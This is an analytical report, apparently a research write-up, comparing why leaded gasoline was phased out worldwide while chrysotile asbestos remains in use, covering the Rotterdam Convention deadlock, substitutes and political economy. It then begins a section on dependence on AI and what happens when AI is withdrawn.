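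Richer countries have struggled to control the asbestos they already have. According to IBAS, only Poland and South Korea run national removal programs with firm deadlines, and they don't expect to clear their asbestos roofs until 2032 and 2033. Controlled use may be achievable in a modern mine, but it isn't a realistic policy for roofing, because it requires poorer countries to manage new asbestos better than richer countries have managed what is already in place.

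### Importers that are moving away

Countries that use a lot of asbestos can stop. Ukraine, Brazil and Iran were among the eight largest consumers in 2003, and all three now have bans. Taiwan restricted one use after another for several years and has issued no permits to make asbestos products since the start of 2018. Thailand has no ban, but its consumption fell by more than 70 percent between 2003 and 2023.

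Their manufacturers could replace the asbestos in fiber cement with cellulose and synthetic fibers such as polypropylene. The new sheets look and install much like the old ones, so for a household they are close to a drop-in substitute, though the factory has to change its recipe and some of its equipment. Steel sheets are another option, but they rust, and without added insulation they are hotter in the sun and noisier in the rain.

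In March 2025 India's education ministry banned asbestos in two networks of schools run by the central government. This is only a small step, because the order leaves the market for houses, farm buildings and factories untouched. Kazan-Allen was too hopeful in taking it as a sign that India was "actively phasing out asbestos". Still, selling asbestos roofs to parents is harder to defend now that the ministry has conceded that children should not sit under them at school.

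## Why the Rotterdam Convention has never listed chrysotile

The member states of the Rotterdam Convention considered chrysotile at ten meetings between 2006 and 2025. Most wanted to add it to Annex III, the treaty's list of chemicals subject to prior informed consent, but a few blocked it every time. Adding a chemical requires consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop a listing.

### How a chemical gets onto the list

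The procedure starts when a government bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment and notifies the treaty's secretariat. The Chemical Review Committee, a group of government-nominated experts, then checks the notification against the treaty's criteria. It checks, for example, that the government evaluated the risks before acting, but it does not reassess the chemical's dangers itself. Two notifications from different regions must meet the criteria, according to *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The committee then writes a guidance document on the chemical and recommends listing it.

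Chrysotile got through these steps quickly. Australia, Chile, the European Community and others notified the secretariat of their restrictions. In February 2005 the committee recommended listing chrysotile, and it adopted the guidance document a year later, according to *Chrysotile asbestos*, an official history from the Rotterdam Convention.

In the last step, the Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of the member states, or "parties", decides whether to list the chemical. If no party objects, the chemical is listed. Each party then states whether it will accept imports of the chemical, refuse them or accept them on certain conditions, and exporting countries must make sure their companies comply. Exporters must also label the chemical and supply safety data sheets.

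A country with few customs inspectors can already ban chrysotile imports under its own law, but its inspectors have to catch the shipments. If the convention listed chrysotile, Russia and Kazakhstan would also have to stop their companies from shipping it there. Countries that wanted chrysotile could still buy it.

People nevertheless often describe a listing as a ban. For example, Chemistry World's *Action on white asbestos blocked by top exporters* reported in 2017 that the meeting had failed to agree "to ban" chrysotile.

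Governments were already deadlocked over chrysotile before the first COP. In November 2003, under an interim version of the procedure, they added four other types of asbestos but put off a decision on chrysotile. In September 2004 they added TEL and again failed to agree on chrysotile. Scoop's *UN-Backed Treaty Defers Decision On Status Of Deadly Form Of Asbestos* reported that by 2006 every other type of asbestos was on the list. The other types had almost no commercial value by then, so listing them cost exporters little. Innospec still earned most of its income from TEL, but no government blocked TEL's listing.

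### Who objected

The official history records the outcome of each COP but not who objected. Most of the names below come from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The 2013 names come from The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos*, and the 2017 names come from *Rotterdam Convention discredited as chrysotile asbestos fails to be listed*, a statement by the global union federation IndustriALL.

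| COP | Objectors | Their grounds, or other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Ukraine, and Russia (not yet a party) | Too little evidence of risk; Iran and Ukraine also say that known substitutes are more hazardous |
| 2008 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam, and Russia (not yet a party) | Russia says that nobody has proved chrysotile causes cancer and that 60,000 jobs depend on it |
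| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam | Kazakhstan and Ukraine cite a lack of data; Canada defends controlled use |
| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe | Parties defer the decision |
| 2015 | Official history records only a deferral | Parties set up a working group on the treaty's effectiveness |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe | Russia wants chrysotile removed from the candidates for listing |
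| 2019 | Official history records only a deferral | Parties list two other chemicals |
| 2022 | Official history records only a deferral | Four pesticides also fail |
| 2023 | Official history records only a deferral | A proposal for a new annex narrowly fails |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia dispute the evidence; Belarus, India, Kyrgyzstan and Laos cite their economies |

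Some published lists of blocking countries are wrong because they include observers, which can speak at a COP but cannot block a decision. Several accounts of the 2017 meeting count seven blocking countries. One of them, *Asbestos blocked for 6th time from hazardous substances list*, from the Philippine union federation NTUC Phl, includes Belarus. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the 2025 meeting welcomed Belarus as a new party. Belarus may have spoken against the listing in 2017, but it could not have blocked it, so six is the better count.

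The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *International Toxics Convention Wrecked* names eight opponents of listing chrysotile in 2008. Four of them (India, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines) had only agreed to the chair's proposal to postpone the decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 28 October 2008* (2008). But the campaigners had reason to count them as opponents, since postponement keeps chrysotile off the list as effectively as an objection.

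The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–24 June 2011* (2011) describes how the objectors changed within a week. On Tuesday, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam and Zimbabwe spoke against the listing. On Wednesday, India announced that it could accept the listing in a "spirit of consensus", and the chair of the talks asked it to lead discussions with the others. Then an exporting country that had not yet stated its position said it would not join a consensus under any conditions. This was almost certainly Canada, which had not objected on Tuesday but was among the final five objectors. Russia and Zimbabwe were not, probably because neither had finished joining the treaty.

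Canada had also kept quiet in 2008, declining to tell campaigners its position. A government that wants to protect its exports can stay silent as long as another one objects, so more governments probably oppose listing than openly object. According to *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025), China, one of the three largest producers, was neither a supporter nor an opponent in 2025.

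Several early objectors have changed sides. Peru supported the listing by 2008 and Iran by 2025. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, when its mines were idle. India also changed sides but was objecting again by 2013. Kyrgyzstan, although not a major producer, is the only country that objected at all six meetings for which the table names objectors. In 2025, 33 countries and the European Union spoke for the listing, including Brazil, whose own mine was still exporting. But new objectors such as Laos and Belarus had replaced those that left, and under the consensus rule even a large majority cannot list chrysotile while any country objects.

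### The objectors' case and the replies

Russia and Kyrgyzstan told the 2025 meeting that there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful. This is the weakest of the objections, because a 2024 study funded by Russia's own health ministry linked chrysotile to lung cancer and mesothelioma.

The objectors also lost the argument about procedure. In 2006 Kyrgyzstan and Russia complained that the committee had relied on notifications that governments had already considered before the treaty took effect. UN lawyers advised that a notification stays valid even if governments fail to agree on the chemical. After a long debate, the parties formally agreed that chrysotile met the requirements for listing, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 October 2006* (2006).

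The parties still did not list chrysotile, because the treaty does not oblige the COP to follow the committee. Canada argued that the COP was a body for policy decisions, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 October 2006* (2006) records. Sudan replied that failing to list chrysotile would damage the treaty's credibility. Canada was right about the rules, but its argument meant that a party could block a listing without any scientific reason. Countries that oppose listing other chemicals may have learned from this episode. In 2025 Argentina, Iran and Russia blocked the listing of various chemicals and refused even to agree that the chemicals met the criteria.

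A more serious objection is that companies and officials treat a listing as a ban. In 2008 one delegate called listing "a de facto technical barrier to trade". Latin American governments made the same complaint about pesticides in 2025. They said private certification schemes, which farmers often need to satisfy to export their crops, automatically prohibit listed pesticides. Brazil presented a proposal on the problem and wanted two UN agencies to reconsider guidelines that count every listed pesticide as highly hazardous.

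The draft report of the Rotterdam Convention (2025) summarizes two replies. Observers said that the main certification schemes already classed the disputed pesticides as hazardous, although the treaty had not listed them. A delegate speaking for a group of countries cited a study that had found no conclusive evidence that listing affected the price of certain pesticides or international trade in them. Neither reply rules out some effect on trade, but the complaint about certification has little to do with chrysotile, which is not a pesticide.

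For chrysotile, objectors worry more about jobs. An employers' confederation from Kazakhstan emphasized jobs in the chrysotile cement industry, and Russia said in 2008 that 60,000 of its own jobs were at stake. But a listing would eliminate jobs only if importing governments refused chrysotile or their citizens became less willing to buy it. Trade can continue under the consent procedure. The European Commission pointed out in 2008 that the European Union was exporting the pesticide endosulfan to 16 countries that way. Objectors who cite jobs are therefore assuming that some importing countries would refuse chrysotile if given the choice, which is the choice the treaty is meant to give them.

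At the convention's 2019 meeting, an Indonesian named Subono said he had an asbestos disease and represented other victims, according to *Rotterdam COP9* by IPEN, a network of environmental groups. He had worked for 14 years at a company that used chrysotile from Russia, Brazil and Kazakhstan.

Poorer countries also argue that rich ones want more chemicals on the list but do not pay enough to help replace them. Cuba said in 2011 that it could not support further listings until the treaty had a reliable source of money. Since 2016 a group of 14 African countries has tried to amend the treaty's article on technical assistance. The European Union opposed the amendment in 2025 because it thought existing funds already provided such help.

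The demand for aid is reasonable, since removing old asbestos roofs and treating sick workers cost money. Several countries that supported listing chrysotile also asked for this kind of help. But little evidence suggests that aid would have ended the deadlock. None of the six objectors in 2025 cited a lack of aid as its reason, and Russia and Kazakhstan had exports to protect.

Aid may have helped to get fenthion listed. African countries use this pesticide against flocks of grain-eating birds. The parties agreed in 2015 that it met the criteria but listed it only in 2025. One observer wondered whether technical support, such as a recent webinar on other ways to control the birds, had led to the change. Other delegates suspected that no company had an interest in fenthion any more, although the same observer said that it was still in production.

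### Attempts to get round the veto

Supporters of the listing first tried to make it easier to accept. In 2006 New Zealand proposed listing chrysotile but delaying the effect until the parties had dealt with the objectors' concerns. In 2008 Switzerland offered six options, including introducing voting and creating a separate annex for chemicals on which the parties could not agree. Others would have delayed the consent procedure for particular countries or asked parties to apply it voluntarily in the meantime.

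Most delegates preferred to keep the consensus rule, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–31 October 2008* (2008). Norway was among them, although it wanted chrysotile on the list. Argentina warned that voting on Annex III would weaken the treaty, and Japan said the drafters had intended listing to require consensus. The United States and Russia, which had not yet joined, suggested they might stay out if the parties abandoned the rule.

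In 2011, the European Union proposed a voluntary scheme under which parties could choose to apply prior informed consent to chrysotile until the next COP. A UN lawyer explained that the scheme would have no legal consequences, but several developing countries still feared that it would create obligations in practice, and the proposal failed. The European Union and 66 countries then declared that they would keep working to list chrysotile. The African Group said that it would have to consider regional restrictions on the chrysotile trade.

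One suggested way to break the deadlock would be to let a two-thirds majority decide when every effort at consensus has failed. The draft rules of procedure include this provision, but it is still in square brackets because the parties have never agreed to it. In 2011 the secretariat proposed removing the brackets, but some developing countries refused. In 2025 the parties postponed the question again.

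Removing the brackets would not be enough to list chrysotile, because Article 22 of the treaty separately requires consensus for changes to Annex III, and a rule of procedure cannot override the treaty. The parties would have to amend the treaty.

The treaty itself is easier to amend than its list of chemicals. If consensus fails, three quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment to the treaty. In 2023 supporters used this route to propose a new annex for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the COP had failed to list. Countries that ratified the amendment would have applied the consent procedure to those chemicals. The proposal missed the three-quarters majority by a "slim margin", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

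The annex might have disappointed its supporters even if it had passed. It would have bound only the countries that ratified it, and Russia and Kazakhstan had strong reasons not to. An importing country could have recorded its refusal of chrysotile, but neither Russia nor Kazakhstan would have had a duty to stop shipments. The annex would have been more useful for chemicals whose exporters were willing to join.

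Some governments that want chrysotile listed use the veto to protect other chemicals, so reforming the rule is also harder than winning a majority vote on chrysotile would be. Argentina, Ecuador and Paraguay supported listing chrysotile in May 2025 but blocked the listing of the weedkiller paraquat at the same meeting. Iran also supported listing chrysotile, but blocked two pesticides. Under majority voting, these governments would gain little from a chrysotile listing and could lose the power to block the listing of chemicals their farmers use. This probably explains much of the resistance to voting.

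### Kazakhstan's proposal of 2025 and the meeting in Panama

Kazakhstan, one of the countries causing the deadlock, proposed to solve it by removing unresolved items from the agenda. If three consecutive Conferences of the Parties (COPs) discussed an item without reaching a decision, it would no longer go automatically to the next one. A party could bring it back through the normal procedure with updated notifications and new data. Attempts to list chrysotile had by then failed at nine COPs. *Outcomes of the Triple Conference of the Parties to the Chemical Conventions*, by the environmental group HEJSupport, gives chrysotile as an example of an unsettled item.

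Kazakhstan argued that the change would save money and stop meetings from debating the same evidence again and again. Repeated debates do cost money, especially for poor countries that struggle to pay for delegates, as the African Group had complained in 2011. But the change would have rewarded obstruction, because an objector could have forced supporters to start again just by holding out for three meetings.

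Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe, Argentina, Ecuador and Guatemala asked for a smaller group to consider Kazakhstan's proposal. Allan and colleagues report that the European Union, Switzerland, Japan, Colombia and many others opposed it. Colombia, the European Union, Guinea and Tonga suggested the reverse, that the parties should vote on a chemical after three failed attempts to list it. The meeting referred Kazakhstan's proposal to a working group, and Kazakhstan later withdrew it. Allowing a vote after three failures would require amending the treaty, so supporters would need the same three-quarters majority as in 2023.

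The next COP is tentatively scheduled for April 19 to 30, 2027, in Panama City. The parties have put chrysotile on the provisional agenda, along with the bracketed voting rule and seven other chemicals left over from 2025. Countries do sometimes drop their objections, and the 2025 meeting listed the pesticides fenthion and carbosulfan, the latter eight years after the committee had recommended it. But chrysotile has waited longer than any other recommended chemical, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), and Russia and Kazakhstan still mine it. A listing in 2027 is unlikely unless both countries drop their objections.

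### Would a listing have reduced the use of chrysotile?

More than 70 countries have banned asbestos without the treaty listing chrysotile, and a listing would not have forced the remaining buyers to do the same. By Castleman's figures, India, China, Russia and Kazakhstan used about 70 percent of the world's chrysotile in 2023. The treaty's prior informed consent procedure applies only to imports, and China, Russia and Kazakhstan mine most or all of the chrysotile they use. India imports its chrysotile, but its government opposes the listing and would presumably have consented to the shipments.

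The history of TEL also suggests that the direct effect of listing chrysotile would have been small. Governments added TEL to the consent procedure in 2004, yet Innospec continued to sell it to Indonesia, then to Iraq, and to Algeria until 2020. Asking an importing government for its consent does not stop a sale if that government wants the product or if the seller has bribed its officials. The pesticide study that delegates cited in 2025 also suggests a small effect, though finding no conclusive evidence that listing has an effect does not prove that it has none.

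A listing could have mattered more in smaller countries with few inspectors and no experts of their own. These countries would have received the guidance document and a formal request to decide whether to accept imports, and exporting governments would have had to enforce any refusal. Some delegates from developing countries said in 2008 that a listing gives regulators leverage in negotiations with industry. A listing might also have made it harder to send chrysotile through countries that ban it, such as Turkey, because the exporting government would have had to check the destination's decision.

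If the convention had listed chrysotile, the requirement for hazard labels, which manufacturers resisted in Indonesia, might have had the largest effect. The labor group Solidar Suisse and some unions told the 2025 meeting that lobbyists argue chrysotile is safe and needs no warning because the treaty doesn't list it. A listing would have taken that argument away and required exporters to label the fiber. The labels would have warned factory workers who open the sacks, but not necessarily the people who later cut the roofing sheets.

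A listing in 2006 would probably have reduced the use of chrysotile slightly, mostly outside the largest markets. The fact that some governments have objected for two decades is weak evidence of a larger effect, because a government that already sends a delegation can block a listing just by saying no. Even a small expected loss of sales would be reason enough to do so.

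## Why leaded gasoline ended worldwide and chrysotile has not

A treaty listing would probably have reduced the use of chrysotile only slightly, so most of the reasons it is still on sale must lie elsewhere. Leaded gasoline and chrysotile differ in at least seven ways that could matter:

| | Leaded gasoline | Chrysotile |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One major maker of TEL by 2001 | Independent producers in Russia, Kazakhstan and China, and in Brazil until the 2026 ruling |
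| Substitute and its cost | Unleaded gasoline, at up to about 2 cents more per liter | Cellulose or synthetic fibers, at perhaps $2 more per roofing sheet |
| New technology that made the old product unusable | Catalytic converters, which lead ruins | None |
| Who bears the harm | Everyone near traffic, above all children; a blood test detects exposure | Miners, factory workers, builders and people who live with old roofs; cancers appear decades later |
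| Who loses from a ban | The additive maker and some refineries | Mining companies and their towns, asbestos-cement factories, buyers of cheap roofs |
| Need for treaty consent | None for a national ban; governments listed TEL in 2004 | None for a national ban; a few governments have blocked listing since 2006 |
| Aid to late movers | A UN partnership with oil companies and carmakers | Mainly advice and campaigning, with no industry partnership of this kind |

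The cost of a substitute can change during a phase-out. In the United States, unleaded regular cost 8.1 percent more than leaded in 1986 and 0.9 percent more in 1990, according to Probe International (2011), a Canadian environmental group. That drop exaggerates how much cheaper unleaded fuel became, because by 1990 "leaded" gasoline contained so little lead that the two fuels cost nearly the same to make. But the group reports that the average North American premium, about 2 cents a liter, was roughly half what Canadian economists had forecast.

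Drivers of older cars faced few other costs from switching to unleaded fuel. In *The Phase-Out of Leaded Gasoline in the EU*, Löfgren and Hammar (1999) concluded from the available evidence that using unleaded fuel in cars without catalytic converters did not significantly change expected maintenance costs.

### Late starters finished faster

Some countries took decades to remove lead from gasoline and others only a few months. Hilton (2006), in the Journal of Environment and Development, found that countries that started later generally finished faster. Much of their speed came from taking at least one "giant step," his term for a very large cut within two years. Hilton thought late starters had probably learned from their predecessors how to speed up a phase-out.

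By the 1990s, governments could read how other countries had converted refineries and that most old engines ran well without lead. But New Zealand had access to the American evidence too, and its officials found reasons to ignore it. As late as 1987, the health department's chief air pollution officer argued that the country had few cars per square kilometer. Wilson and Horrocks point out that this figure doesn't measure the density of cars in its cities.

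The fuel market is a rival explanation. Once the large economies had switched, any importer could order unleaded gasoline as a standard product. After 2000, some African importers switched within weeks, while Indonesia and Algeria, which depended on their own refineries, missed their targets by years. This difference suggests that lessons from abroad were not the main factor, since they should have helped both groups about equally.

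Some of the pattern could also be an artifact of when Hilton published, in 2006. A country that started its phase-out in 2000 and had finished by then cannot have taken more than six years. Countries that started late and moved slowly were still selling leaded gasoline, so a comparison of completed phase-outs would leave them out.

*Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) measured how long countries took to cut asbestos consumption to a quarter of its peak. Britain took 25 years from its peak in 1960, Hungary took 14 years from 1980, and Chile took four years from 1995. The paper then used a Cox model, which estimates the chance that a country still above that level will reach it in a given year. This allowed the analysis to include 11 countries that were still above the level as well as the 38 that had reached it.

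Consumption fell faster in countries where it peaked later. A country that peaked a decade later had about a 50 percent higher chance of reaching the threshold in any given year, though the true increase could be anywhere from 5 to 114 percent. The dates are also rough, because the data have one figure every ten years until 1970 and one every five years from then until 1995.

Countries that started phasing out either product later moved faster, so their speed cannot explain why only leaded gasoline disappeared. This pattern applies only to countries that have begun to give up a product, whereas India used far more chrysotile in 2023 than in 2003. Allen and colleagues thought the asbestos market might start to shrink faster, but world consumption stayed on the plateau it had reached by 2015.

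Our World in Data suggests that other important problems could be solved as fast as sub-Saharan Africa removed lead from its gasoline. The continued use of chrysotile is a reason for caution about that suggestion.

### Income

Rich countries gave up asbestos first. *National Use of Asbestos in Relation to Economic Development* (Le, Takahashi and colleagues, 2009) compared consumption with income per person in 135 countries from 1920 to 2003. In high-income countries, asbestos use rose with income until income reached about $10,000 to $15,000 a year, in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. Use then fell, and was close to zero above $20,000. Economists call this inverted U an environmental Kuznets curve.

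By early 2009, 21 of the 28 high-income countries in the study had banned asbestos, compared with 19 of the 63 middle-income countries and none of the 40 low-income ones. All 49 countries of sub-Saharan Africa, most of them poor, had stopped selling leaded gasoline by early 2006. Poverty therefore does not prevent a government from giving up a dangerous product if the replacement is cheap and easy to buy. The comparison is imperfect because low-income countries used only 0.16 kilograms of asbestos per person in 2003, and some may have seen no need for a ban.

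Le and colleagues worried that poorer countries would follow the rich ones, using more asbestos as long as their economies grew. India has done so, but global consumption fell by more than a third between 2003 and 2023.

### Corruption, lobbying and democracy

Economists often use the lead content of gasoline to measure how strict a country's environmental policy is, because governments control it directly and figures exist for many countries. Damania, Fredriksson and List found in *Trade liberalization, corruption, and environmental policy formation* that corruption was associated with weaker policy in a mix of rich and poor countries between 1982 and 1992.

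Cole, Elliott and Fredriksson (2004), in *Endogenous Pollution Havens*, studied 33 countries over the same years and asked whether the effect of corruption depends on foreign investment. They reasoned that foreign companies with more at stake will offer larger bribes for weak rules. But new companies also increase competition, which gives a government less reason to tolerate pollution for the sake of high output and low prices. They therefore expected foreign investment to lead to stricter rules where officials are honest and weaker rules where they are corrupt.

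The results fit this theory, but the effects are small or unstable. In one of the main estimates, an extra point on a corruption scale from 0 to 6 went with only 0.016 grams more lead per gallon in countries with average foreign investment, and about 0.2 grams more where investment was one standard deviation higher. The same estimate implies that more corruption went with less lead in countries where foreign investment was below about 8 percent of GDP. A one-standard-deviation increase in foreign investment itself cut lead by an estimated 0.70 grams per gallon in one version of the analysis but by only 0.05 grams in another.

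Fredriksson, Neumayer and colleagues (2005), in *Environmentalism, Democracy, and Pollution Control*, compared the maximum lead content that 104 countries allowed in 1996. They give the unit as grams per liter, but their values run from 0 to 85, so they are almost certainly hundredths of a gram. On that reading, the average limit was 0.40 grams per liter, and the main results were these:

| Difference between countries | Difference in the lead limit (grams per liter) |
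|---|---|
| Largest party's vote share 10 points lower, at average turnout | 0.07 lower |
| Income per person twice as high | 0.06 lower |
| Ten more environmental groups | Less than 0.01 lower |

Competitive elections were associated with noticeably less lead in gasoline, particularly where turnout was high. Turnout by itself had no detectable effect. The result for environmental groups depends on which directory the researchers used to count them. Among developing countries, it was not statistically significant with the directory for 1996, but it was with a later, fuller directory after they removed groups founded after 1996.

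The same study reports that countries with stronger vehicle lobbies had higher lead limits, but this finding is close to circular. The researchers measured the lobby's strength by multiplying vehicles per person by leaded gasoline's share of the market. Countries where most gasoline is leaded will tend to allow more lead, whether or not anyone lobbies. When the researchers separated the two parts, market share mattered more than vehicles per person.

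Per Fredriksson is an author of all three studies, and two of them cover the same years, so together they give less independent support than three unrelated studies would. None of them measured bribes or lobbying by TEL sellers.

Evidence from the last years of leaded gasoline points the same way but is also hard to interpret. LEAD Action News' *How the various factors relate to the continued use of leaded petrol* (2011) quotes a report by a researcher named Cooper, who compared countries on an index of perceived corruption. Countries that still used leaded gasoline in 2006 were more likely to be corrupt, though Cooper did not consider the practical difference substantial. The difference was larger by 2010, but only six countries still used leaded gasoline at the start of 2011, and several were in political upheaval, so it is hard to separate the effect of corruption from that of conflict.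 Algeria, the last country to end leaded gasoline, was the least corrupt in Cooper's 2010 group.

### Countries that gave up lead but kept chrysotile

Comparing what the same government did about the two products is a better use of the cross-country evidence. Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan still used leaded gasoline in 2006, according to Cooper's list. All three had stopped by 2011 but still use chrysotile. India, China, Russia and Indonesia, the other large users of chrysotile, have also stopped using leaded gasoline.

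Income, corruption and political system can help to explain why Algeria finished phasing out leaded gasoline after Kenya, but not why Uzbekistan gave up leaded gasoline and kept asbestos roofs, because within one country they are the same for both products. That difference must come mainly from the products and the industries behind them. National conditions may still matter indirectly, since a poor country may cope easily with a small rise in the price of gasoline but struggle with a more expensive roof.

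### Ranking the explanations

**The catalytic converter and cheap unleaded gasoline** probably did the most to end leaded gasoline. The last countries to switch could benefit even without many converter-equipped cars, because they could buy the unleaded fuel that refiners were already making for everyone else. No invention has made asbestos cement unusable the way the converter made leaded gasoline unusable in cars that had one. A builder can put a chrysotile roof on any new house, and it will work just as well if the neighbors choose steel or cellulose cement.

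Leaded aviation fuel, which is still on sale for lack of a drop-in substitute, supports this explanation.

Another reason chrysotile use continues is that Russia, Kazakhstan and China mine it, and their governments can protect the producers. Their exports also make it easier for countries without mines, such as India, to keep using the fiber. By contrast, none of the last six countries to sell leaded gasoline is known to have made the additive, tetraethyl lead (TEL), so ending its use did not threaten a mining town or an export industry at home.

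The number of suppliers also affects prices. At the average price Innospec charged Indonesia, a refinery that added 0.4 grams of lead per liter spent about 0.6 cents a liter on TEL, which it could put toward another source of octane instead. Chrysotile buyers can choose among producers in several countries and pay only about $500 a ton.

But having one supplier did not end leaded gasoline. TEL was left with a single major maker because most customers had already stopped buying it, and that maker bribed officials to keep the rest. Asbestos production also became concentrated, but the trade continued. Allen and colleagues count 20 producing countries in 1980 and six in 2013, four of which mined 99 percent of the total. A single supplier does make an ending more final, because when it stops, customers have no one else to buy from.

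A chrysotile ban does little economic harm to a whole country but can severely harm a town. Allen and colleagues found that asbestos bans had no significant effect on GDP growth, though they note that asbestos was usually too small a part of an economy for such a test to detect one. They also report that employment in the two Quebec regions with asbestos mines fell by about 16,000 after the mines closed in 2011, then recovered within two years. The mines had employed only several hundred people by then, so most of that fall must have had other causes, and we can learn little from the regional figures about what happened to the miners.

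**The delay before asbestos cancers appear** is nearly as important, and may be the best explanation for demand in countries without mines. A country that began using chrysotile heavily in the 1990s may have seen few of these cancers yet, and many poorer countries do not count them at all. In the study by Le and colleagues, 25 of the 28 high-income countries had reported deaths to WHO from mesothelioma or cancer of the pleura (the lining of the lungs), compared with only 5 of the 40 low-income countries. Exposure to chrysotile is also heaviest among workers, whereas lead harmed the children of ministers and business owners too.

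Aid and persuasion probably shortened the phase-out of leaded gasoline in Africa by years, but they worked because there was a cheap product to switch to. The World Bank review *Phasing Out Lead From Gasoline* (Lovei, 1998) lists political commitment, coordination and public support as necessary for success. This is reasonable advice, but commitment is hard to measure separately from the result, since a government that finishes a phase-out will look committed. A similar campaign for chrysotile could help importers convert their factories, but it would have much less to offer Russia or Kazakhstan.

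The treaty veto is the least important reason for the difference. Leaded gasoline ended without a treaty requiring countries to stop using it, and dozens of countries have banned asbestos without a treaty listing for chrysotile. Le and colleagues warned in 2009 that leaving chrysotile off the list might expand its use in poorer countries, but total consumption has fallen since then. A product with protected producers and hidden harm may still need outside pressure more than leaded gasoline did. But governments block the listing largely to protect the trade, so the veto is more a result of the industry's survival than a cause of it.

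### What two cases cannot separate

Nearly every difference between the two cases made leaded gasoline easier to end. Nobody can calculate how much each one contributed, so the ranking of the explanations is a judgment. The effects of the catalytic converter and the low cost of unleaded fuel are especially hard to separate, because refiners learned to make unleaded gasoline cheaply after converters had created a huge market for it. Perhaps a low price alone would have been enough to end leaded gasoline, as it might be to end the use of chrysotile in roofing if governments subsidized the substitutes.

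It is equally hard to tell how much governments' inaction on asbestos is due to the delay before the cancers appear and how much to who gets them. If asbestos made roofers ill within a month, governments might act quickly, or they might still neglect roofers for being poor. Comparing asbestos with lead doesn't resolve this, because lead harmed people of every class and was also easy to detect in their blood.

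The chrysotile phase-out may also just have started later. Countries adopted partial asbestos bans in the 1970s, but full bans began only in the mid-1980s, more than a decade after the United States and Japan started to restrict lead. Leaded gasoline took about half a century to disappear, and at the same pace chrysotile would disappear in the 2030s. That is unlikely because consumption has plateaued since 2015, though a ban in India could quickly change the outlook.

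## What AI dependence is and what happens when AI is withdrawn

People have compared AI with asbestos since at least 2019 and with leaded gasoline since at least 2024. Most were warning about hidden harm or corporate greed. Fewer asked what happens when people who rely on AI have to do without it, which matters more for a phase-out. There is now some evidence from doctors, programmers and a few occasions when AI services failed or a government blocked one.

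### The published comparisons

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, told a medical conference in 2019 that AI resembles asbestos because it turns up everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it. People might regret its hidden effects only when it is "already too hard to get it all out", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* He also made the narrower claim that AI in health care could turn out like asbestos if people did it badly. The Center reports his example of image software that identified a cat as guacamole after students changed a few pixels.

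In 2025, the writer Cory Doctorow called AI "the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society" to warn of a different danger (Wilkins, *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*). He expects companies to fire staff and replace them with AI that can't do the work. He predicts that when the AI companies run out of money and shut off their models, the former staff will have retrained or retired, and nobody will do the job. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, replied that Doctorow misunderstands what AI is and where it is going.

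Miessler has the better case on AI's ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), found that AI overtook human experts on a growing set of well-defined tasks between 2023 and 2026. But Doctorow's point about lost staff doesn't depend on AI being bad at the job. A company has more reason to lay people off if AI does their work well, and it would then lose more if the AI disappeared.

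In *AI and Gasoline*, a post to a privacy mailing list, Weinstein (2026) compares AI to leaded gasoline because the fuel's makers knew of its dangers and of alternatives but chose lead for profit. *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), from the newsletter Changing Lanes, makes a similar comparison and stresses the critics whom General Motors ignored. The history is sound, but instead of naming an alternative to AI, Weinstein argues that everyone could live without its applications, in which case there would be little dependence to end.

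*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay, compares AI to PFAS, persistent chemicals also found in some chlorine plants. DuPont's toxicologists linked PFAS to liver enlargement in rats around 1961, and the company suppressed the evidence. The essay argues that some harms from AI may also build up slowly, for instance when hiring software keeps ranking certain candidates a little lower. It also acknowledges where the comparison fails. Regulators deal with a fairly limited set of chemicals, but the number of AI models keeps growing, and a small change can make a model more or less safe. Restricting a system that produces text also raises questions of free expression, which industrial chemicals do not.

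Bjarnason's *AI and Asbestos* objects to weighing AI's benefits against its harms at all, and argues that defenders of asbestos reasoned the same way. This objection goes too far, because EPA also weighed costs against benefits in its 1985 analysis of leaded gasoline, and that analysis supported removing nearly all the lead.

None of these writers shows that AI does harm on the scale of lead or asbestos. Zittrain and Doctorow are the most useful here because both describe something that is hard to remove.

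### Use, skill and dependence

Withdrawing AI can harm a person who no longer does a task well alone, an organization that has arranged its staff and software around AI, or a public service or army.

People can use a tool every day and still manage without it, so figures on AI use do not measure dependence. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 21 percent of American workers did at least some of their work with AI by late 2025, up from 16 percent a year earlier. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people three times, the share who treated AI as normal for routine work rose from 19.0 to 65.2 percent. The paper takes this as a sign of deskilling, but more use does not by itself show a loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) makes the same point about AI companies' usage data, which record what people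 do with AI but not whether they are becoming more or less able to do it alone.

### Evidence that people lose skills

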